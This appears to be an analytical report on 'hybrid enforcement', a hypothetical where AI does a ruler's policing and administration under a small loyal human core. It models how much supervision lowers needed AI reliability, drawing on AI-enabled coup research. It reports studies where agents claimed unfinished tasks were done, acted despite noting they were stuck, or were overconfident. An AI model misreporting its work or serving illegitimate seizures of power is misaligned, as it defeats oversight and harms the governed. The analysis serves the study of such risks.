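# Hybrid enforcement: a small loyal human core supervising AI

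## What hybrid enforcement is and why human cooperation limits power

In hybrid enforcement, AI systems do most of the work of policing, administering and punishing a population, while a small group of trusted people, the *human core*, authorises, reviews and corrects that work on a ruler's behalf. The *bulk work* consists of the many routine coercive and administrative decisions that AI makes or carries out, such as who gets a fine, who may travel and whose name goes to the police.

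Hybrid enforcement is hypothetical. It matters to people who study illegitimate seizures of power because rulers have always needed many people to do the work of enforcement, and those people could refuse.

### Why a tyrant needs helpers

The French judge Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student around 1552, that a tyrant's power depends on a chain of people rather than on guards and weapons. He wrote that archers at the palace gate turn away the shabby and unarmed but do little against armed plotters, and that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. In his account, five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred more profit under them, and those six hundred put six thousand in charge of provinces and finances. Below the six thousand come a hundred thousand, and eventually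 millions, tied to the tyrant through the same chain.

The figures are rhetorical, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Each person in the chain stays because the person above provides something, such as a post, a cut of the takings or protection from the law. La Boétie also noticed that a farmer or craftsman only has to do what he is told, whereas a favourite near the top has to guess what the tyrant wants before being asked. Whatever replaced the favourites would have to do some of that guessing too.

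Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked how the few manage to govern the many when force is always on the side of the governed. He answered that they rule by opinion, meaning the belief that the present government is as useful as any other that could easily take its place, together with beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. He thought this was true of the harshest military regimes as well as the freest governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers, the mamluks or the praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion".

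La Boétie thought that profit held the whole chain together. Hume disagreed, arguing that the hope of reward and the fear of punishment can strengthen a ruler's authority but cannot create it. Nobody expects wages from a man whom nobody else obeys, and such a man can hurt only a few people by himself. On either account, the ruler has to keep many armed people persuaded to obey, and they can change their minds.

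The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, built this into a distinction between power and violence. Power, in her sense, is people's ability to act together, and it lasts only as long as the group does, while violence relies on implements. She argued that a government's weapons are always far better than its subjects', but that this advantage holds only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. When they stop, the weapons change hands, as happened within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution. Arendt also cited the French student revolt of 1968 to show that commands were not enough to secure the army's backing. President de Gaulle had to travel to Germany to see General Massu and win that backing with concessions.

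### Robot soldiers and loyal AI

Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could overturn the superiority of power over violence, because they would remove the human factor completely and might permit "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". She had made the same remark a little earlier in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, where she also repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". That prediction was badly wrong about timing, which is a reason to be cautious about newer ones.

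Arendt's exception covers a ruler with no helpers. Elsewhere in the same book, she conceded that the number of helpers a tyrant needs "may be rather restricted". She did not ask how restricted it could become under hybrid enforcement, where machines do most of the work and a few people supervise them.

Even the push-button ruler would still need some human helpers. Discussing Arendt's remark in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz saw military drones as prototypes of her robot soldiers and pointed out that people still have to build, program and maintain them. He did not find this very reassuring, because a programmer or an electrician can justify their job to themselves far more easily than a secret policeman can, and so has less reason to refuse. Berkowitz gives no evidence for this judgement about human nature, but it is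 plausible. If it is right, the ruler gains more than the smaller number of helpers suggests, because those who remain are also less likely to refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in detail how AI could replace a ruler's human helpers. The report, published by Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy, starts much as La Boétie did, from the point that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy, and this spreads power through society. AI that is loyal to one person would undo that, group by group. Robots would replace soldiers, who might not fire. AI officials would replace civil servants, who can use their discretion, refuse an order or leak it to the press. Strikes would lose their force once AI could do the strikers' jobs. After a successful coup,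 the new ruler could also replace even the allies who had helped, the modern equivalents of La Boétie's five or six who have the tyrant's ear.

Forethought gives several reasons why anyone would build AI with such loyalties. Leaders want it and already have the authority to press for it, emergencies weaken scrutiny, and correct behaviour is hard to specify when the law, the chain of command and ordinary ethics conflict. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat buys robot soldiers whose developers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order.

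The argument depends on a strong assumption about AI capabilities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing control, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers fully. In April 2025 they described such capabilities as far beyond those of existing systems. The argument therefore applies to extremely capable AI and does not show how much a ruler could do with less capable systems.

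Forethought touches on partial automation, writing that full automation "won't happen overnight" and that a military need not be wholly automated to be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson gave rough numbers, saying that the plotter wins if 10 per cent of the automated forces are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

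But that claim is about the days in which somebody seizes power, and holding on to power is a different job. In the interview, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers took power in a coup and later gave way to a more democratic government, because discontent had spread through society and the country could not function well without the cooperation of people outside the army. This single, briefly told case illustrates the mechanism more than it proves it, but it suggests that a few battalions cannot do all the work of holding power. Somebody has to process permits, collect fines and notice who has stopped turning up, every day, for years. Governments often leave legal powers unused for lack of staff, as Forethought notes, and cheap AI labour would let them enforce the law selectively against opponents and watch many more people.

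### The arrangement in between

Hybrid enforcement lies between an all-human force and the full replacement that Forethought describes. AI does most of the work, while a small human core *authorises* certain actions before they go ahead, *reviews* some of the AI's decisions, and *corrects* those it thinks wrong by stopping or reversing them. The AI has to handle routine cases well enough that a few people can deal with the rest, but it need not surpass top experts at anything.

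Imagine a state in which AI makes a million decisions a day about whom to fine, under which rule and how much, and about who may travel between districts. If a clerk could settle a hundred cases a day, the same work would take ten thousand clerks, and any of them could lose a file, warn a neighbour or join a strike. These clerks are the lower part of La Boétie's chain. Under hybrid enforcement, the ruler dismisses them and keeps, say, a hundred people.

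Hybrid enforcement can look a lot like responsible practice from the outside. Forethought itself recommends keeping people in charge of autonomous weapons, for instance by giving junior officers command of small groups of them, so that a general can direct a large force only through human subordinates. It also proposes requiring several people to approve an order before it takes effect. Both designs place humans above machines, as hybrid enforcement does, but Forethought wants officers who might refuse an order, while a ruler picks the human core in the hope that its members never will. Even a small group may not stay loyal, however. La Boétie listed several emperors whose closest favourites killed them.

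### What counts as an error

The standard for judging whether AI is reliable enough for this role is the ruler's own. An *error* is an AI decision that fails that standard, even if a human later corrects it. The *error rate* is the share of AI decisions that are errors.

In the invented state, the AI makes an error when it does something other than what the ruler wants. It might fine the wrong man because his face resembles someone else's, or grant a travel permit to a journalist whom the ruler wants to confine to the capital. If the ruler orders the AI to cancel every permit in a rebellious town and it refuses because the order is unlawful, that is also an error. So is going further than the ruler wants, as when the ruler wants fines for everyone at a demonstration and the AI also revokes the travel permits of the demonstrators' parents, which sets off a larger demonstration.

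The error rate here measures how often the AI departs from what the ruler wants, not whether it treats people justly. A state could fine a hundred thousand people for attending a funeral and have an error rate of zero, provided they all attended and the ruler wanted them fined. The two standards differ most where safety work succeeds. Forethought wants military AI that sometimes refuses an order even when a commander insists that the order is legal. Each such refusal protects the public but counts as an error to the ruler. Good scores on ordinary office tasks are therefore a poor guide to reliability in this role, because an AI system could process honest permit applications almost perfectly and still be useless to a tyrant if it refuses the cases he cares about most.

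Much of the ruler's standard may exist only in the ruler's head. The favourites whom La Boétie described paid attention to the tyrant's words, tone of voice and glance, but an AI system that handles permits has only the instructions and records it has been given. It will sometimes follow the written rule exactly when the ruler wanted something else, and nobody will know about the mistake until the ruler complains.

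### Two expectations

Hybrid enforcement stops serving its ruler when its error rate is too high, because it fines too many loyal people, lets too many opponents travel freely, or leaves too many orders unexecuted. The *reliability threshold* is the highest error rate the ruler can tolerate. People who think about the human core can reach opposite conclusions about where that threshold lies.

One might expect supervision to make mediocre AI good enough. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the invented state produces ten thousand wrong decisions a day, which might be more than the ruler can survive. If the human core catches most of them, the ruler can make do with AI that would be useless on its own. The relief factor, which is how many times higher the AI's error rate can be with supervision than without it, would then be large. The danger would arrive earlier than Forethought's assumption implies,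 and anyone waiting for AI that can replace every soldier and official would notice it too late.

The opposite expectation is that a few people cannot meaningfully supervise so much. If a hundred reviewers split a million decisions a day, each gets ten thousand, which leaves 3.6 seconds per decision over ten hours of unbroken work. They also aren't told which decisions are wrong. The core could review only a sample, but then it would miss most errors. If this is right, supervision adds little, the AI has to be nearly good enough to run the state unaided, and hybrid enforcement becomes possible only shortly before full replacement does.

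Both expectations seem reasonable, but neither follows from the history of tyrants, because no tyrant has had subordinates of this kind. Which one is right depends on how many wrong decisions reach a member of the core, how many of those the member recognises as wrong, and how often the correction comes before the harm is irreversible.

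## How much supervision lowers the reliability AI must reach

How much supervision helps depends on three rates. The *reach rate*, q, is the share of wrong decisions that reach a reviewer from the human core. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of those that the reviewer recognises as wrong, and the *timely correction rate*, c, is the share of recognised errors that someone stops or undoes in time. Their product, qdc, is the share of all errors that supervision removes.

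The model built on these rates is original to this report. It only counts errors, and closely similar models exist in quality control and machine learning.

### Counting the errors that remain

Let e be the AI's error rate. A share e(1 − q) of all decisions is wrong and never comes before a reviewer. Reviewers see but let through a further eq(1 − d), and they recognise another eqd(1 − c) too late. Most of the terms cancel when added, and the remaining error rate is

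e(1 − qdc).

Suppose the ruler can live with a final error rate of T. Without supervision, e can be no higher than T. With supervision, e(1 − qdc) can be no higher than T, so e itself can rise to T/(1 − qdc). The relief factor is therefore

F = 1/(1 − qdc),

and the reliability threshold is T × F. A ruler who can tolerate 0.5 per cent of decisions being wrong needs AI that is right 99.5 per cent of the time if nobody supervises it. The table shows how far supervision lowers that requirement.

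| Share of errors removed (qdc) | Relief factor (F) | Rate needed at each stage, if all three are equal | AI accuracy needed for a final error rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 27% | 99.49% |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 46% | 99.44% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 63% | 99.33% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 79% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 96.5% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

The relief factor F grows slowly at first and then very fast as supervision removes a larger share of errors. Removing half of all errors only doubles the error rate that the ruler can accept, and a factor of 10 requires a success rate of about 96.5 per cent at every stage of supervision.

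The product of the three shares cannot exceed the smallest, so the weakest stage limits F. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the errors they see, F cannot exceed 5, even if they see every error and make every correction in time. If they see only 3 per cent of errors, F cannot exceed 1.03, however well they are trained.

### How many decisions the core can review

The share of decisions that the core can review is

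s = KH/(Nt),

where K is the number of reviewers, H the minutes each has per day, N the number of decisions per day and t the minutes per review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses the same ratio for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, dividing the reviewer time available by the volume of work times the time each item needs. Naito calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis.

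The invented state makes a million decisions a day, with an error rate of 1 per cent. If its core has 500 reviewers instead of a hundred, and each spends six hours a day on reviews at six minutes a case, they can review 30,000 cases a day, or 3 per cent. Reviewing every case at that pace would take nearly 16,700 people, more than the ten thousand clerks the AI replaced.

Suppose the core picks its cases at random, so q is also 3 per cent, and suppose d is 80 per cent and c is 90 per cent. Of the day's 10,000 errors, 300 reach a reviewer. The reviewers recognise 240 of these and correct 216 in time. F is about 1.02, so these 500 people make almost no difference to how reliable the AI has to be.

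The result changes a great deal if the core sees the cases most likely to contain errors. *Escalation*, in which an AI system passes a case to a human because it is unsure or lacks authority, might concentrate errors in the reviewers' queue. Suppose that the reviewed 3 per cent of cases contains 80 per cent of the errors. Reviewers then see 8,000 errors, recognise 6,400 and correct 5,760 in time. F rises to about 2.4 with no increase in the reviewers' number or skill. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, makes a similar point, that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on appointing competent ones.

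However, a detection rate of 80 per cent may be too high. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports an Anthropic test in which only 13.6 per cent of paid testers refused a dangerous command. At that detection rate, the core corrects 979 errors a day and F falls to about 1.1, even though the queue still contains 80 per cent of the errors.

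Capacity also limits the relief factor, F, however good the reviewers are. For the ruler who tolerates 0.5 per cent, a relief factor of 10 would mean the AI makes 50,000 wrong decisions a day and the core corrects 45,000 of them. But the core only has time for 30,000 reviews a day. Even if every case in the queue were an error and the reviewers never failed, the AI's error rate could be no higher than 3.5 per cent, a relief factor of 7. With the detection and correction rates of the example, the maximum relief factor is about 5.3. A ruler therefore cannot treat F as a fixed multiplier and rely on the same 500 people to compensate for ever worse AI.

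Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the number of decisions, N, keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the reviewers delays the day it exceeds their capacity by only 2.6 years. That argument concerns institutions that anyone can send work to. A ruler has more control over N, because fewer rules mean fewer decisions. However, unrest probably adds cases at the worst time.

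### Errors that reviewers add

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, by reversing decisions that were right. If they wrongly reverse a share f of the correct decisions they see, the full formula for the remaining error rate is

e(1 − qdc) + f(s − qe).

In the example with a well-chosen queue, the reviewers see 8,000 errors and 22,000 correct decisions. If they reverse 5 per cent of the correct decisions, they add 1,100 errors a day. That leaves 5,340 errors instead of 4,240, and the net gain falls from about 2.4 to about 1.9.

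The same 5 per cent rate of wrongful reversals does far more damage when the core picks cases at random. The reviewers then see 29,700 correct decisions, reverse 1,485 of them, and correct only 216 real errors, so the ruler would be better off without them. The ruler would also be better off without the core that has the well-chosen queue and the 13.6 per cent detection rate, because it removes 979 errors and adds 1,100.

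Better AI makes this problem worse. If the rest of the example stays the same, with the core doing 30,000 reviews a day and seeing 80 per cent of the errors, reviewers add more errors than they remove once the AI's error rate drops below about 0.24 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a lower figure would lower that threshold. But reviewers who are wrong fairly often can help only on cases where the AI is wrong more often than they are.

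### Related models in quality control and machine learning

Factories often cannot inspect everything they buy. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects. Otherwise the inspector checks the entire batch and replaces every defective item. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, gives the average share of defects left afterwards, the *average outgoing quality*, as

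p_a × p(N − n)/N.

Here p is the share of incoming items that are defective, p_a is the chance of accepting a batch, n is the sample size and N is the batch size. If the inspector accepts every batch, p_a is 1 and the formula becomes p(1 − n/N), which is also the remaining-error formula for random review with perfect detection and correction.

Sampling plans remove many defects only when a bad sample triggers a full inspection of the batch, and a small core could not do all those inspections. In NIST's example, the inspector draws 52 items from a batch of 10,000 and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. The invented state would have a hundred such batches a day. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the plan would take about 25,300 reviews a day, which the core can manage, but would lower the error rate only to 1.96 per cent. At 12 per cent, it would lower the rate to 1.38 per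 cent but take about 885,000 reviews a day. These figures assume that every batch is equally bad. If the errors were concentrated in a few batches, the core would remove many more of them with the same effort.

NIST's formula also assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, instead let inspectors miss defects and reject good items. Missed defects raise the share of defects that gets through, but wrongly rejecting good items lowers it, because more rejections lead to more full inspections. Hybrid enforcement differs because a reviewer who reverses a correct decision creates a wrong one, while a factory that swaps one good part for another loses only time and money.

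The other related idea is *selective prediction*, in which a classifier may abstain from cases it is unsure about. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes such a system by its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. A designer can fix the coverage and minimise the risk, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. Here the human core's capacity fixes the coverage, which is 97 per cent in the example. If the queue contains 80 per cent of the errors, 2,000 errors remain among the 970,000 unreviewed decisions, a selective risk of about 0.2 per cent.

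Selective risk leaves out what happens to the cases on which the classifier abstains. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes them. It models the reliability of the whole system as the share of cases the AI settles times its accuracy on them, plus the share humans review times the reviewers' success rate. The model is easy to apply to the invented state, whose reviewers leave 26,660 of their 30,000 cases correctly decided. That is about 89 per cent, which happens to be close to the 90 per cent the paper assumes.

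They applied the model to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits, in which the AI answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. The AI also stated its confidence in each answer, and the least confident answers went to human review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to reach 76 per cent reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. A ruler who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference in how much supervision they need.

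Nobody reviewed the cases in this experiment, so the reviewers' 90 per cent accuracy is an assumption. That assumption also capped every arrangement at 90 per cent reliability, because none of the 16 systems was right that often even on the answers it was most confident about. In the invented state, where the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time would make decisions in ordinary cases less accurate. That reviewer is useful only in a queue like the example's, where 27 per cent of the cases are errors.

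The clinical audits also give a rough test of the assumption that 3 per cent of cases could contain 80 per cent of the errors. The accuracy figures that Chatrath and colleagues report imply that the less confident half of cases contained between 56 and 70 per cent of the errors, depending on the system. They also report that the chance of a randomly chosen correct answer having a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 56 and 71 per cent. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a chance of 71 per cent would mean that the invented state's queue contained only about 13 per cent of its errors, and F would be about 1.1. For the queue to contain 80 per cent of the errors, that chance would have to be about 98 per cent.

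This extrapolates from hard medical questions to routine decisions, and a state could choose cases by signs other than the AI's own confidence. How well such signs work also varies with the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared ways of ranking a small language model's answers by confidence. Ranking them by the model's own check of each answer, instead of by how probable it found the wording, cut the error rate among the top-ranked 80 per cent from 36.9 to 27.1 per cent on one test, but only from 44.4 to 39.5 per cent on another. Still, a relief factor of 2.4 looks optimistic for a core that relies on stated confidence alone.

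### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats errors as separate events, each with its own chance of correction, but real errors often share a cause. Suppose the AI misreads a new curfew rule and fines ten thousand night workers in a day. A reviewer who recognises one bad fine can have the rule corrected and all the fines cancelled. That single review removes thousands of errors, so F is higher than the formula gives. But if the AI is confident in its reading, it escalates none of the fines, and F for that fault is 1. AI reviewers that share the AI's faults would make this worse. Unless the core notices shared causes quickly, they probably do the arrangement more harm than good, because one terrible week could bring down the ruler even if the average is good.

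Random review is more useful than its relief factor of 1.02 suggests. A random 3 per cent of the day's decisions would include about 300 of the bad curfew fines, enough for an attentive core to see the pattern. Checking a random sample also shows how often the AI is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a type of work needs no review if people check a number of cases equal to three divided by the acceptable error rate and find no mistakes. For an acceptable rate of 0.5 per cent, that is 600 cases, a small part of what 500 people can review in a day. The result depends on careful checking, since a reviewer who misses errors will also report a clean sample.

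The formula also counts every error as equally harmful, but to a ruler, a wrong parking fine matters less than a travel permit for a general who is plotting a coup. If the core can tell in advance which decisions are dangerous, F understates the benefit of supervision. Suppose 10,000 of the million decisions carry half of all the potential harm, and the core reviews all of those and spends its remaining time on a random selection of the others. With the original detection and correction rates, it prevents about 37 per cent of the harm, a relief factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.02 for purely random review. F overstates the benefit if the most serious errors look routine, as when the AI grants a permit to an unknown student who turns out to be organising the opposition.

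Published models can account for errors that do unequal harm. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a method that assigns fraud cases to reviewers to minimise the cost of errors instead of their number, while keeping within each reviewer's capacity. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method lowered the cost by 8.4 per cent on average compared with simpler methods. This gain is useful but small compared with the difference between reviewing well-chosen cases and reviewing random ones.

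A core that falls behind can also shorten its reviews, which raises s but probably lowers d. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed US patent examiners through promotions that left them less time per application. The examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. In the invented state, halving the review time to three minutes would double the number of reviews. With random review, the core gains nothing if its detection rate also halves. With the well-chosen queue, extra reviews have less to add, because the queue already contains most of the errors. If they raised q from 80 to 90 per cent, a fall in d from 80 to 71 per cent would cancel the benefit.

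Averages over a long period also hide peaks in workload. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset of fraud cases for research on dividing work between humans and AI, sets each expert's capacity by batch, because balancing work over a month is different from balancing it every day. If decisions triple during a week of protests, the core can review only 1 per cent of them, and unused hours from a quiet month do not help. Shorter reviews and sudden peaks both lower F. Only cases that take less than six minutes, such as an obvious mismatch between two photographs, raise it.

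The three rates also depend on one another. The formula remains exact if d is measured on the errors that reach reviewers and c on the errors they recognise. It gives the wrong result if someone measures d on ordinary cases and applies it to a queue of unusual ones. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the cases sent to review may be harder than average, which would lower d. More careful reviews take longer, so a higher d can mean a lower c. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that AI systems are often overconfident even when wrong. An error the AI presents confidently may never reach the core, and if it does, it may well look right to the reviewer.

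Concentrating errors in a well-chosen queue may raise d as well as q. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. In the invented state, one in a hundred randomly selected cases contains an error, compared with more than one in four in the well-chosen queue, so reviewers of that queue have good reason to stay alert. But if the AI's error rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and the core kept reviewing 30,000 cases a day, even a queue with 80 per cent of the errors would contain only 800 of them, fewer than one in thirty-seven cases, and the reviewers would probably start to miss a larger share of them.

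## How an error reaches a supervisor, and whether in time

A wrong decision reaches the human core if a reviewer picks it in a random audit, the AI escalates it, or somebody complains. Each route catches different errors and takes a different amount of time.

### What random audits find

Auditing a random 3 per cent of decisions leaves 97 per cent of the errors uncorrected. Audits are far better at finding *systematic faults*, which make the AI repeatedly wrong in the same way. Suppose a fault spoils one decision in a thousand. The chance that none of 3,000 randomly chosen cases shows it is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent, so 3,000 reviews have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault at least once. At six minutes a case, the 500 reviewers in the invented state could complete them in 36 minutes.

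This calculation does not depend on the total number of decisions. If the state made ten million decisions a day instead of one million, the core could review only 0.3 per cent of them and would correct an even smaller share of the errors, but 3,000 random reviews would still have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the fault. A small group can therefore monitor the general behaviour of a very large system even when it cannot check most individual decisions.

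Reviewers may still see a fault's errors without recognising the fault. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 errors, and only about three of them come from this fault. One time in five the sample contains at most one, which will look like an accident. Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise 80 per cent of the errors they see, they need 3,750 reviews for a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault even once. At the 13.6 per cent detection rate from the Anthropic test, they need about 22,000. A fault that spoils only ten decisions a day would take about 300,000 reviews, which is ten days' work for the entire core.

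As with the misread curfew rule, repairing a fault can matter much more than correcting individual errors. A fault that spoils one decision in a thousand causes 1,000 errors a day in the invented state. At the detection and correction rates used earlier, random review would correct about 22 of them. A repair prevents all 1,000 each day for as long as it holds. The relief factor does not count this benefit, because a repair lowers the AI's own error rate. If ten such faults caused the AI's entire 1 per cent error rate, repairing five would help the ruler as much as catching and correcting half of all errors.

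How much of this benefit a ruler would get depends on what causes the errors. Ten thousand unrelated errors have no common source to fix. When errors do share a source, a badly worded instruction is easy to rewrite, but a habit the AI picked up in training may have no single place where anyone can fix it, and retraining can introduce new faults.

Auditors also need records that match what happened. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email and file access. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. A reviewer who read only the agent's report would have missed those failures.

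### Escalation and confidence

The usual way to decide which cases to escalate is a confidence threshold. The AI carries out a decision if the estimated chance that it is right is high enough, and otherwise asks a human.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where the threshold should lie. Let W be the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a human review. Acting on a decision that has a chance p of being right costs (1 − p)W on average, while asking always costs R. Asking is therefore cheaper whenever p is below

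1 − R/W.

If making a mistake is four times as bad as having to do a review, the AI should ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure. For the general's travel permit, where a mistake might be a thousand times as bad for the ruler as a review, it should ask unless it is 99.9 per cent sure.

The formula assumes that the ruler can buy as many reviews as he likes at a fixed price, but the core in the invented example can do only 30,000 a day. If the ideal thresholds sent it 200,000 cases a day, most would wait, so the thresholds would have to fall until the AI escalated only 3 per cent of all cases. Lower thresholds raise coverage but leave more errors among the cases that the AI settles alone. The ruler can choose how to balance coverage against errors, but only better estimates or more reviewers can improve the trade-off.

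The estimates need to be good in two separate ways. They are *calibrated* if the AI is right on 90 per cent of the decisions in which it has 90 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias works like a change of threshold. If an AI overestimates its accuracy by ten points and its threshold is 90 per cent, it will act on decisions that are only 80 per cent likely to be right. A ruler who knew the bias could cancel it by raising the threshold.

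The estimates must also separate right decisions from wrong ones, and calibration does not guarantee that. An AI system that is right 99 per cent of the time and reports 99 per cent confidence in every decision is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the core choose which 30,000 cases to look at.

### Whether AI agents know when to ask

Confident errors never trigger an escalation, and recent tests found many of them. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models 100 difficult programming tasks and then asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct. The estimates averaged 73, 77 and 61 per cent, but the models' actual success rates were 35, 22 and 27 per cent.

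A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. When asked to look for bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct, the second copy rated 45 per cent of the failures at least 70 per cent likely to be correct, down from 72 per cent. A rule that escalated anything rated below 70 per cent to a human would still have missed nearly half of the failures.

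These tasks were much harder than deciding a parking fine, and an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time has far less room to be overconfident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used tasks closer to bulk work. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions on such things as loan applications and abusive comments, then asked each model whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

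The eight models also differed greatly in caution. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when told that a prediction had a 53 per cent chance of being right. The smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point only at 91 per cent, and two other models were so cautious that the fitted figure was above 100 per cent. Neither size nor model family predicted these differences, so a ruler could not infer one model's caution from another's and would have to measure it again after every change of model.

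Sometimes the AI lacks information that only a human has, and should ask for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 300 programming and database tasks from which they had removed or obscured several necessary details. One task was to count the quick pit stops in a motor race, with no definition of "quick". The agents could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about the missing details.

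The four models solved between 75 and 89 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the details, but between 4 and 24 per cent when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The tasks were designed to be impossible without asking, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary work.

The share of missing details that the agents asked about is a more useful figure for hybrid enforcement. It ranged from 14 to 61 per cent on the database tasks and from 24 to 36 per cent on the programming tasks. If the reach rate in the invented state were as low as these shares, instead of 80 per cent, the relief factor would be between about 1.1 and 1.8. Some agents also noticed a problem and carried on. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

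An AI often finds a reason to ask a human only after it has begun work. In 97 of the 263 pairs of tasks in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, the reason to stop emerges only as the agent uses its tools. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. A system that sorts cases for human review before the AI starts on them would miss most gaps of this kind.

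Agents may also ask permission less often in real work than tests of their judgement suggest. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, showed ten models short scenarios with a proposed action, such as deleting a file, and had them choose whether to act or ask permission. The models then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked less often when carrying out the tasks, with the largest drop from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent of cases. The two settings differed in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop. Still, a ruler who tested the AI only by asking what it would do could badly overestimate how often it would escalate.

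AI can also ask for help too often. *Soteria* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 handled requests from a shop's customers. The model took the required action in only 57 per cent of the tasks that called for one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of those, it had already found the customer, the order and the product, and only had to make the exchange. Too many needless escalations would swamp a small core. If the AI in the invented state escalated one decision in ten, the core would receive 100,000 cases a day and have no time for 70,000 of them. In the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about too few missing details, so raising or lowering a single threshold for asking would not fix both problems.

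Outside the laboratory, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found some sign that agents ask at sensible times. Across half a million sessions, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data also cannot show how often it should have asked but did not.

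Training improves a model's choices about when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model on worked examples of the cost calculation and told it how accurate its predictions were likely to be. It then chose almost perfectly between acting and escalating, even on a kind of case it had not trained on. When it was not told its likely accuracy, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time.

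*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes teaching an agent to estimate its chances of success by training its confidence on whether each attempt eventually succeeded. The typical gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. That weakness matters for bulk work, where the AI makes the same kind of decision hundreds of thousands of times and the human core needs to know which few went wrong.

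Training of this kind also requires somebody to find out which decisions were right. If the AI gives a travel permit to a student who is quietly organising the opposition, the ruler may not learn of the mistake for months.

### Complaints

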